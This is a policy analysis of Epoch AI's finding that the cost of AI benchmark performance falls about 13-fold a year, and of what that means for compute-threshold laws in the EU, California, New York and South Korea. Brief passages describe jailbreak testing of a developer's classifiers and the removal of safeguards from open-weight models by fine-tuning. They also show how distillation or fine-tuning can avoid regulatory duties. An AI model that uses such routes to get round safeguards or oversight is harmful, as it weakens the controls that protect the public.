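# What a 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of AI performance means for the spread of dangerous capabilities and for compute-based regulation

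## Using, running and training a model, and why regulators count compute

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine what text comes out when a user puts text in. To train the model, a developer has computers work through an enormous body of text and adjust the parameters a little at a time until the model predicts that text well. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. Training is very expensive but happens about once per model, while inference happens billions of times and costs little per answer.

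Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests falls about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of using a model, called inference, and not the cost of building one. Governments base many of their rules for powerful AI on the amount of computation used in training. The 13-fold figure therefore doesn't establish that building a dangerous model gets 13 times cheaper every year and that the rules will soon be useless, though that conclusion may turn out to be partly right.

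### Tokens, benchmarks and FLOP

Models read and write text in tokens, pieces about as long as a short word, and developers charge by the token. The cost of a question therefore depends on the price per token and the number of tokens the model reads and writes. That number matters more than it used to because, since late 2024, developers have sold "reasoning" models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before giving an answer, and customers pay for those tokens too.

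A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for example, is a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at doctoral level. Researchers can pick a score on a benchmark, find the cheapest model that had reached it at each date, and track how the price of that performance changes.

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic, such as a single multiplication. FLOP measures the total amount of computation and FLOP per second measures its speed, much like miles and miles per hour. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute. A single A100 would need about a thousand years to reach it, so developers train on thousands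 of chips at once.

For most language models, anyone who knows two numbers can estimate the training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, in which case the formula counts only that fraction. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Its training compute is about 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold.

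The same counting gives the compute needed to use that model. Inference doesn't adjust the parameters, so each token takes only two operations per parameter, and a thousand-token answer takes about 7.6 × 10^12 FLOP. The developer could serve about ten billion such answers before inference had used as much compute as training. Popular services do reach that point. Most AI compute goes to inference, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which cites an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90% of its workload.

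A developer can also calculate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the hours they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. One of the European Commission's examples took 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which at half of peak speed comes to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts either method if the developer believes the answer is right to within 30%.

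Deciding which compute to count is harder. Under the guidelines, a developer counts the compute it used to generate private synthetic training data, including samples it discarded, but not the compute used in failed experiments. In distillation, where a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, it also leaves out the compute that trained the stronger model. Much of a distilled model's ability can therefore come from compute that isn't in its official count.

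### Three ways to obtain a capability

Someone who wants a model that finds security holes in software can pay a developer for access, download a model and run it themselves, or train one.

Buying access costs the least to start. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for *Claude Fable 5.2*, its strongest generally available model for technical work, according to the product page. At the cheap end, Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks model prices on his blog, recorded OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.20 and $1.20 in July 2026. A 5,000-token answer costs 20 cents from Fable and 0.6 cents from Luna.

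Both models are closed. Their parameters, also called weights, stay on servers the developer controls, and customers can only send requests. The developer can therefore refuse to serve a particular customer, a particular topic or everyone. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 in June 2026, it sold the same underlying model to the public as Fable and, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of approved partners as Mythos. On Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation, and pass them to a weaker model. The company also keeps all traffic for 30 days to look for misuse. At one point it suspended access to both models, and later restored it.

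More than 1,000 hours of outside attempts to break these safeguards produced no universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats them whatever the request. The UK's AI Security Institute nevertheless made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic concedes that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough to develop that it catches attackers before they succeed.

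The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters as a file, and users who download it pay for hardware instead of tokens. The 3.8-billion-parameter model above fills about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a good laptop can run it. A model near the frontier is too large for a laptop. One copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips, by the 2024 estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts AI chips at tens of thousands of dollars each, so buying them would cost something like a million dollars. Renting takes far less money up front. Thirty H100s cost $54 an hour at the hourly rate of $1.80 per chip that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024. A lone user wastes much of that money, though, because a private machine sits idle between questions, while a commercial service keeps its chips busy with many customers.

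Once the file is public, its developer can no longer refuse anyone access to the model. Chip sellers and cloud companies can still refuse customers, but a cloud company would have to monitor its customers' work to know which model they were running. The developer's classifiers and account checks run on its own servers, so they don't apply to copies run elsewhere. Any caution the developer trained into the model remains in the file, but a new owner can try to remove it by fine-tuning, a short further round of training on chosen examples. According to Heim and Koessler, fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the compute of the original run. Some companies also host open-weight models and charge by the token. They can refuse a customer too, though the customer may find another host.

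Training a model from scratch doesn't require access to anyone else's model, but it is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024, and one of 10^26 about $70 million. The European Commission, citing Epoch AI, puts the cost of 10^25 at tens of millions of euros. The $7 million estimate covers only chip rental for the final run, at an hourly rate that Heim and Koessler call optimistic. It excludes staff and experiments, so it is best read as a minimum.

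Neither sum is enough to train a frontier model today. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. By Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, though that sum covers all the company's computing and not one training run. Governments and the suppliers of chips and data centres can stop a frontier training project. The resulting model has whatever safeguards its developer chooses or the law requires.

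### How far the 13-fold figure reaches

The 13-fold figure measures the fall in the price of buying access to a model, and only part of that fall carries over to someone running a downloaded copy. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of similar price data, attributes the decline to economic forces, more efficient hardware and more efficient algorithms. If a developer cuts its profit margin, someone with a private copy saves nothing. Better chips help that person once they can get them, and better algorithms help if someone publishes the weights of a model that uses them.

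The figure is at best indirect evidence about the cost of training. A method that gets the same ability from fewer parameters can make a model cheaper both to train and to run. But developers can also spend more on training a model to reduce the cost of running it. Another of the European Commission's examples has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens. It is about a sixth the size of the 3.8-billion-parameter model, so it needs about a sixth of the computation to produce each token, but it took 1.7 times as much compute to train.

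Developers commonly accept a less efficient training run in return for a model that is cheaper to serve. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared the size of models with the size that would make the best use of their training budgets, and found that the ratio has fallen by about 42% a year. The price of computation has fallen more slowly than the cost of AI performance. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more computing performance each year since 2023.

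A reasoning model can also make up for less training by working longer on each question. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match a GPQA Diamond score that models with ten times the training reached with about 111,000, roughly a fourteenth as many. The analysis puts the general rate higher, at about 25 times the inference (1.4 orders of magnitude) for a tenth of the training. Past a certain number of tokens, scores stop rising, and models with more training stay ahead at any given number of tokens. Still, this trade becomes more affordable as tokens get cheaper, so falling inference prices can matter to rules about training even if the cost of training stays the same.

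### Why regulators count training compute

Regulators would presumably rather measure danger itself, but they can't test what a model can do until it is finished, or count its users until it is released. Developers can work out training compute before training starts, and they have good reason to because large runs are expensive. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's science service, think a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the main run begins that its model will cross a given compute threshold. EU law builds on this by requiring developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

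Regulators count compute partly because it is expensive. A high enough threshold exempts startups and university laboratories and applies to companies that can afford to comply.

Large training runs are also hard to hide. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, they require tens of thousands of chips and up to dozens of megawatts of power, in buildings that can cover several football fields. Anyone can copy data, algorithms or finished weights at almost no cost, but two people can't use the same chip at the same time. Concealment is still possible, since a data centre could sit underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite photograph of the building won't show what the computers inside are doing. Cloud companies can help because, as Heim and Koessler point out, they can check how much computing a customer used without looking at the customer's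 data or model design.

Counting compute is useful to regulators only if compute affects what a model can do. The case that it does rests on scaling laws, the empirical finding that models get better at predicting text, fairly smoothly and predictably, as their training compute grows. Models that predict better tend to have more abilities, and more abilities tend to bring more risk. Each of these links is loose, and Heim and Koessler, who favour thresholds, call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They want to use it only as a first filter. In their view, crossing the threshold should trigger notification and testing, and the test results should determine which precautions a developer has to take.

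They also argue that training compute is hard to game. With the same methods, a developer that uses less compute gets a weaker model, but it could deliberately lower the model's benchmark score and lose very little.

But methods change, which causes problems for a fixed threshold. As chips get cheaper, smaller developers can afford to exceed it, and the rules start to cover companies they were meant to spare. That is a reason to raise the threshold, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they make models below it more capable. Erben and colleagues added in 2025 that the link between compute and capability had already weakened, partly because reasoning models gain ability when they are run.

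One question is how fast a dangerous capability spreads from the developer that first has it to many other actors, and whether those actors get it through an account the developer can close or as a file nobody can take back. The other is whether rules based on training compute or a developer's spending still cover the right models.

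## What Epoch AI measured

In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked how the cost of reaching a fixed score on AI benchmarks has changed since 2023. He worked with his Epoch AI colleague Luke Emberson and summarised the results with Bye for the group's newsletter. According to their summary, the research used five benchmarks covering mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill such as chess. Two of them are GPQA Diamond, a science exam, and FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

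Roodman and Emberson tracked a fixed-performance price, the lowest price on a given date at which any available model reaches a given score.

Epoch AI counts the price per question, which can rank models differently from the price per token. A model priced at $1 per million tokens costs 5 cents a question if it writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, while one priced at $10 per million costs 2 cents if it answers in 2,000 tokens. Many models also let users choose how long they reason, so spending more on the same model can raise its score. The cheapest way to reach a given score might be a weak model that reasons for a long time or a strong one that barely reasons, and this can change whenever a developer releases a model or cuts a price.

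### The March 2025 estimate

Adamczewski (2025), in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, made a simpler version of this measurement for Epoch AI. His data show how the method works. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, not far above the 25% that random guessing gets on questions with four options. These are the models that successively lowered the price of scoring at least 33%:

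| Release date | Model | Price per million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| 26 February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| 10 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| 13 December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

To get a yearly rate, Adamczewski fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the price, which assumes the price falls by the same factor every year. The line for this score falls from about $53 to about 8 cents over 21 months, or 40-fold a year. Using only the first and last actual prices would give about 27-fold, so the choice of method matters quite a lot with just six data points.

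The price per token of the best available model has fallen nowhere near 13-fold a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens when it was the best model on the market, and Claude Fable 5.2 now costs $8 per million tokens for input and $40 for output. The large falls are in the price of matching what an older model could do.

In the 2025 study, Epoch AI found that prices had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year across six benchmarks and a range of scores. The slow end matches the data for HumanEval, a programming test, at the level of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The fast end matches GPQA Diamond at the level of GPT-4o, where Adamczewski had four models released within seven months. The price fell about 63-fold in that time, from $7.50 to 12 cents, and the yearly rate is higher because it extends that decline to a full year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest drops were all recent and might not last.

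At 13-fold, the 2026 estimate is near the bottom of the 2025 range. That doesn't mean the decline has slowed, because Roodman and Emberson used different benchmarks, different scores and a different unit. The 2025 study tracked what Epoch AI later described as the price per token at an equivalent level of performance. That measure leaves out how many tokens a model writes per answer.

### Thirteen-fold is an average

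Roodman and Bye report that the price of reaching a given score falls by about 47% per quarter. That leaves 53% of the original price after one quarter and roughly a thirteenth after four (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.079).

The rate depends on the kind of task and on how long ago a model first reached the score:

| What the rate describes | Fall per quarter | Fall per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 47% | 13-fold |
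| Game puzzles | 39–43% | 7- to 10-fold |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16- to 19-fold |
| A score that a model has just reached | 66% | 75-fold |
| A score that a model reached two years ago | 32% | 4.7-fold |

The gap between games and mathematics looks small over a single quarter but compounds over time. Over three years, a 7-fold yearly fall in cost divides the cost of reaching a given score by 343, and a 19-fold yearly fall divides it by almost 6,900.

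The age of the score matters even more. The price of achieving a new score halves in about two months, while the price of achieving a two-year-old score takes more than five. Roodman and Bye write that the cost falls half as fast after two years as at first, which is true of the percentage declines (32% compared with 66%) but understates the slowdown in halving time. They suggest that AI companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

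The early rate is probably more relevant for a dangerous capability. If a model becomes able to do something harmful this month, defenders want to know what the same ability will cost in six months or a year, while its price is still falling quickly.

Roodman and Bye also write that the price has fallen 13-fold a year "over the past five years", although their benchmark calculations cover only three. They base the longer period on what they call coarser evidence, which goes back to November 2021, when OpenAI fully released GPT-3. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports that the AI data begin in 2023 and that Epoch AI estimated the earlier figures from research and extrapolated trends.

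Adamczewski's older data fit with this. GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021. By October 2024, a model that scored higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, cost 7 cents. The price fell about 860-fold in just under three years, or slightly more than tenfold a year, though this comparison uses price per token and a single benchmark. The five-year claim is therefore plausible, but there is much less evidence for the first two years than for the last three.

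Roodman and Bye call benchmarks "an imperfect proxy" for what AI costs in the market. They believe their numbers are reasonably representative but warn against treating them as exact. One reader of their summary objected that real work also involves retries, software around the model and a person who checks the output. That reader expected the full cost to fall much more slowly than the price of a correct answer.

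Another reader, Nils Lehr, asked about subsidies. Investors have allowed AI companies to sell at a loss, so prices could fall without the technology getting cheaper. Subsidies would change the rate of decline only if they had grown, and they would have had to grow enormously to explain most of it. At 13-fold a year, prices fall about 2,200-fold in three years. If developers had gone from charging the full cost to charging a tenth of it over that period, the underlying cost would still have fallen about 220-fold, or about sixfold a year.

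### Comparisons with other technologies

Epoch AI says the price of AI performance has fallen faster than that of any other transformative technology it compared. Roodman and Bye estimate that it fell four times faster than the price of DNA sequencing, six times faster than computing, 18 times faster than lithium batteries and 54 times faster than electricity.

"Four times faster" here means that DNA sequencing took about four years to get 13 times cheaper, while AI performance takes one. TechSpot reports that battery prices fell about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024. At that pace, a 13-fold fall takes about 18 years.

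Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reproduces the chart behind these comparisons, which cover widely different periods. The last column of this table converts each multiple into a yearly fall in price. The equivalent for AI is 92%.

| Technology | Period | How many times faster AI falls | Yearly fall in price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2022 | 4 | 47% |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 6 | 35% |
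| Lithium batteries | 1991–2024 | 18 | 13% |
| Electricity | 1892–1973 | 54 | 5% |

The chart covers AI from 2021 to 2026, so it compares five years of AI with averages over two to eight decades for other technologies. Those long averages include slow periods, and a fairer test would compare AI with the best five years of each technology. The cost of AI might still have fallen fastest, but probably by a smaller margin.

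The end dates are a smaller problem, at least for computing. The data stop in 2001, before anyone made chips for modern AI, but Epoch AI separately estimates that a dollar has bought about 49% more performance from AI chips each year since 2023. That means the price of an operation falls by about a third a year, close to the 35% in the older data.

The value of a kilowatt-hour to a buyer is also clearer than the value of a 75% exam score. But the absolute rate at which AI costs fall matters for the spread of dangerous capabilities whether or not the cost of batteries or any other technology has fallen as fast.

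### From 30 cents to $0.0004 per question

Roodman and Bye's main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. They estimate that an OpenAI reasoning model released on 31 January 2025 could reach it for an average of 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004, or four hundredths of a cent. They give the fall as 725-fold. (The rounded prices give 750.)

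A 725-fold fall in price over 18 months is more than 80-fold a year. At 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only about 47-fold in that time, and a question would still have cost more than half a cent. The example is real, but it is a poor guide to how fast prices usually fall.

The starting point is unclear. Roodman and Bye call the January model o3, as do TechSpot and Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. But the model OpenAI released on 31 January 2025 was o3-mini, a smaller model, and the full o3 came out in April. If the 30-cent figure is for the full o3, the fall took about 15 months and the yearly rate was nearly 200-fold. Either rate is far above the average.

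According to TechSpot, Epoch AI's main measure tracks the cost of models that score at least 81.25% on GPQA Diamond. That is exactly three quarters of the way from 25%, the score for random guessing, to 100%. The 75% in the example could therefore be the same level of performance after correcting for guessing, or it could be a different level.

Luna's price per question is so low partly because its answers must have been very short. Luna cost $1.20 per million output tokens in July 2026, so $0.0004 per question covers at most 333 tokens, or about two paragraphs, even if reading the question is free. A 5,000-token answer would cost 15 times as much. By mid-2026, a cheap model could apparently answer three quarters of these questions with hardly any written reasoning. A task that can't be done in a few hundred tokens, such as breaking into a computer network step by step, doesn't benefit from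 the savings on short answers in the same way.

OpenAI controls access to the models at both ends of the example. The economist Tabarrok argues that the threat from open models is smaller than it appears, because the leading developers' closed models are getting cheaper as well as smarter. If he is right about the market, more people will get a capability through an account with a developer, who can still refuse them.

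The fixed-performance price doesn't distinguish between closed and open-weight models. In Adamczewski's GPQA data, the cheapest model at the end was Phi 4, which Microsoft lets anyone download. The previous cheapest, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was closed and cost a cent more per million tokens. A low price can therefore mean either that a capability is cheap to buy from a company that monitors its customers, or that anyone can run it without supervision.

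### How long until a task is affordable

The yearly rate can be turned into a waiting time. Suppose the cheapest model that can do a task charges C dollars for it today, and some group has a budget of B dollars. If the price falls 13-fold a year, then after t years the task costs C / 13^t. The group can afford it when this equals B, which gives:

t = ln(C / B) / ln(13)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If a task costs $100,000 and the budget is $100, C / B is 1,000, and the wait is ln(1,000) / ln(13) ≈ 6.91 / 2.56, or about 2.7 years.

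Because the wait depends on the logarithm of the starting price, a large error in that price changes the date fairly little. If the task really costs $1 million instead of $100,000, the wait is less than 11 months longer. An error in the rate can matter as much. The $100,000 task takes about 3.5 years to reach $100 at the slowest rate, the 7-fold yearly fall for game puzzles, and about 2.3 years at the fastest, the 19-fold fall for mathematics.

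The formula assumes a constant rate, but Roodman and Bye found that the price falls more slowly over time. Adding up the logarithms of the factors by which the price falls each quarter accounts for this slowdown. When a score is new, the price falls 66% a quarter, and the logarithm is ln(1 / 0.34), about 1.08. Two years later, the price falls 32% a quarter, and the logarithm is ln(1 / 0.68), about 0.39. If the logarithm declines in a straight line, it averages about 0.732 over the eight quarters, for a total of about 5.86. The price therefore falls by a factor of e^5.86, or about 350, over the two years.

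So the cost of reaching a new score falls about 350-fold in the first two years, compared with 169-fold at a constant 13-fold a year. It falls about 37-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second. Even at this faster pace, the cost falls only about 136-fold in 18 months, so the GPQA example is still unusual.

Over longer periods the slowdown has the opposite effect. This table shows the wait until a task costs $100, assuming that after two years the price keeps falling at 32% per quarter:

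| Price when a model can first do the task | Wait at a constant 13-fold a year | Wait with the slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |
| $10,000 | 1.8 years | 1.4 years |
| $100,000 | 2.7 years | 2.7 years |
| $1 million | 3.6 years | 4.2 years |
| $10 million | 4.5 years | 5.7 years |

By coincidence, the two methods give almost exactly the same wait for the $100,000 task. The 13-fold average overstates the wait for cheaper tasks and understates it for more expensive ones. The slowdown might also continue past the second year, which would make the waits in the last two rows even longer.

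Both columns count time from when a model can first do the task. A capability that no model has yet has no price, and the 13-fold figure can't be used to predict when a model will first have it. The calculation also treats money as the only obstacle, so it leaves out the developer's safeguards and whatever an attacker needs besides money.

The price of any single capability also falls much less smoothly than the formula implies, because it can fall only when a developer releases a suitable model or cuts a price. In Adamczewski's GPQA data, the price dropped 12-fold in one week in 2024, when Claude 3 Haiku followed Mistral Large, and later barely changed for just over seven months, going from 13 cents to 12. TechSpot reports a similar pattern in the newer data for FrontierMath, where costs changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. A forecast made in 2025 from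 the 13-fold average would therefore have predicted cheap FrontierMath performance too soon, while one that assumed costs would stay flat would have missed the drop a year later.

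## Which rules depend on training compute or cost

The European Union, California, New York and South Korea each have a law that applies to an AI model once its training has used a set amount of compute. None of these laws refers to the price of inference, so a 13-fold yearly fall in that price doesn't by itself change which models they cover. None uses training cost as a trigger either, though New York's did until legislators rewrote it in early 2026. The California and New York laws also include a dollar threshold, but it applies to the developer's yearly revenue. The US federal government has no compute trigger for models.

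| Rule | Trigger | How firm it is | Who can change the number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | A presumption, which developers can contest; the Commission can also designate models below it | European Commission |
| EU guidelines on the Act | More than 10^23 FLOP | Indicative | European Commission |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Fixed | State legislature |
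| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Same as California | Fixed | State legislature |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP | Fixed by decree | National government |

### The European Union

The AI Act has a basic set of duties for all general-purpose models and a stricter set for those with "systemic risk", roughly the potential to do large-scale harm across the EU. A model belongs in the stricter class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which officials are supposed to judge with benchmarks and other technical tools. As a shortcut, the law treats any model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train as having these capabilities unless its developer shows otherwise, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

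A developer that wants to contest the presumption has to submit its arguments when it notifies the Commission. It must show that, because of its specific characteristics, the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the model stays in the stricter class.

The Commission can also put a model in that class when its training used less than 10^25 FLOP. It can act on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts, and it has to apply criteria in an annex to the Act, including the model's size, benchmark results and number of business and individual users. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after a refusal. This power to classify models below the threshold is the obvious one to use on a distilled model that has become dangerous with little training compute of its own. But the Commission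 has to find such a model and justify the classification itself, because developers only have to notify it of models above the threshold.

Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, including with simulated attacks, and must assess and reduce the risks they find. They must report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers it runs on against intruders. Developers that publish an open-weight model under a free licence are normally exempt from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, but not if the model has systemic risk.

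The lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the Commission's 2025 guidelines, though some compliance guides, such as one by Tech Jack Solutions, wrongly credit it to the Act. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Its developer must then meet the basic duties, including a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The 3.8-billion-parameter model, whose training took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, is just below this threshold.

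Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning, at around 1% of the original compute, would use only about a thirtieth of that cutoff. So someone who downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it to remove its safeguards will almost never take on the developer's duties.

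Distillation offers another way around the duties, since the compute that trained the stronger model doesn't count towards the 10^25 FLOP.

The Act requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a rule it adopts itself under powers the law gives it. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three months. In principle, the EU could therefore change the threshold within a year without repeating the full legislative process.

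The Commission has been slow to use its power to change the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported for the regulatory news service MLex that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local companies. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported revising it. In October 2025 the Commission's research arm published six studies on how to regulate general-purpose models, including one on compute thresholds (MLex, *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*, 2025). According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note then listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026 and lowered the priority of work on the systemic-risk criteria.

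Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to changing the threshold, even though observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. The consolidated text of 30 July 2026 still has the original threshold.

The European Union's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted on 8 July 2026, didn't change it either. The package postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI and changed many other provisions, but not the articles on classifying general-purpose models and on their developers' duties. The closest change is that the Commission can no longer give general validity across the EU to a code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply. Instead, it publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate.

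### California and New York

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill with a training-cost threshold, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, measured at market prices for cloud computing. A fine-tuned version of such a model counted separately if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

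A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also written by Wiener, with the same 10^26 threshold. It dropped the cost test and many of the earlier bill's requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the new law as Wiener's attempt to move away from directly regulating how developers operate and rely on transparency and reporting instead. Newsom's objection in the veto also applies to SB 53, since it still covers only the largest models, though a law that mostly requires disclosure perhaps gives the public less assurance.

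SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. According to ZwillGen, these developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model, covering matters such as its intended uses. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires reports of critical safety incidents.

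The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), they must write, publish and follow a framework for managing serious risks. Because the test is based on the company's revenue rather than the model's, a large technology firm meets it with its first frontier model, even if that model has earned nothing. A startup that has raised billions of dollars from investors but sold little has only the lighter duties.

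A developer can't exempt a model above the 10^26 threshold by arguing that it is harmless, and no official can extend the rules to a dangerous model that took less compute. The statute counts the original training run together with any fine-tuning or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. Read literally, the statute could make a small company a frontier developer if it fine-tunes a downloaded model that someone else trained with more than 10^26 operations. Without $500 million in revenue, the company would have only the lighter duties. The statute doesn't mention distillation, so presumably only the compute used to train the distilled model itself counts.

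California can't adjust the number as easily as the EU can. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether and how to update the definitions, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The legislature would then have to pass a law to adopt them.

New York's RAISE Act originally relied mainly on dollar thresholds. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the compute cost more than $100 million, and models distilled from one of these if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Its duties applied to a "large developer", which Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes as a company that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train frontier models.

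The $100 million test could have mattered more than the 10^26 compute threshold. Heim and Koessler estimated that a 10^26 run cost about $70 million in 2024, so a model could have passed the compute threshold without meeting the cost test. As chips improve, $100 million pays for more compute, so a fixed cost test would have exempted larger training runs each year.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it, and signed the changes on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that the final version takes its definition of covered models from California. This removed both the $100 million test and the $5 million rule for distilled models. The loss of the $5 million rule, which never took effect, matters more for the spread of capabilities because it was the only provision in these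 laws written specifically for cheap copies of frontier models.

New York replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Davis Polk writes that from 1 January 2027, developers will have to file disclosures, report safety incidents and publish detailed documents on how they manage risk, and that the most demanding duties will apply only to large developers.

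New York's Department of Financial Services, which normally supervises banks and insurers, will enforce the law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), it also has broad power to write rules under the law. This could let New York adjust the details faster than California. But the 10^26 figure is in the statute, so changing it probably requires another act of the legislature.

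### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act and the decree that fills in its details took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The decree sets a training-compute threshold. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports that the science ministry, in its notice of the draft decree, classed AI systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP as "high-performance". Operators of these systems may have to manage risks and protect users throughout a system's life, and tell the government how they do this. The threshold counts cumulative compute, which suggests that later rounds of training add to the total.

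The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* mistakenly gives the threshold as 10^26 operations per second. Reaching that speed would take roughly 320 billion A100 chips, so the threshold would cover no developer.

Because the number is in a decree, the government can change it without passing a new law through parliament. The original decree gives some idea of how long that might take. It went from a September 2025 version to taking effect in January in about four months, with the ministry announcing in late December that it would finalise the text largely as drafted. That is faster than the EU has moved on its own threshold, though the ministry had a fixed deadline because the Act was about to take effect.

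South Korea has enforced the rules lightly so far. According to Yoo (2025), in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*, the ministry refused to suspend the duties but promised to suspend fines temporarily. Officials call the safety duties for frontier AI a world first, according to Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. That claim depends on not counting the EU's rules as those of a country.

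### Federal rules in the United States

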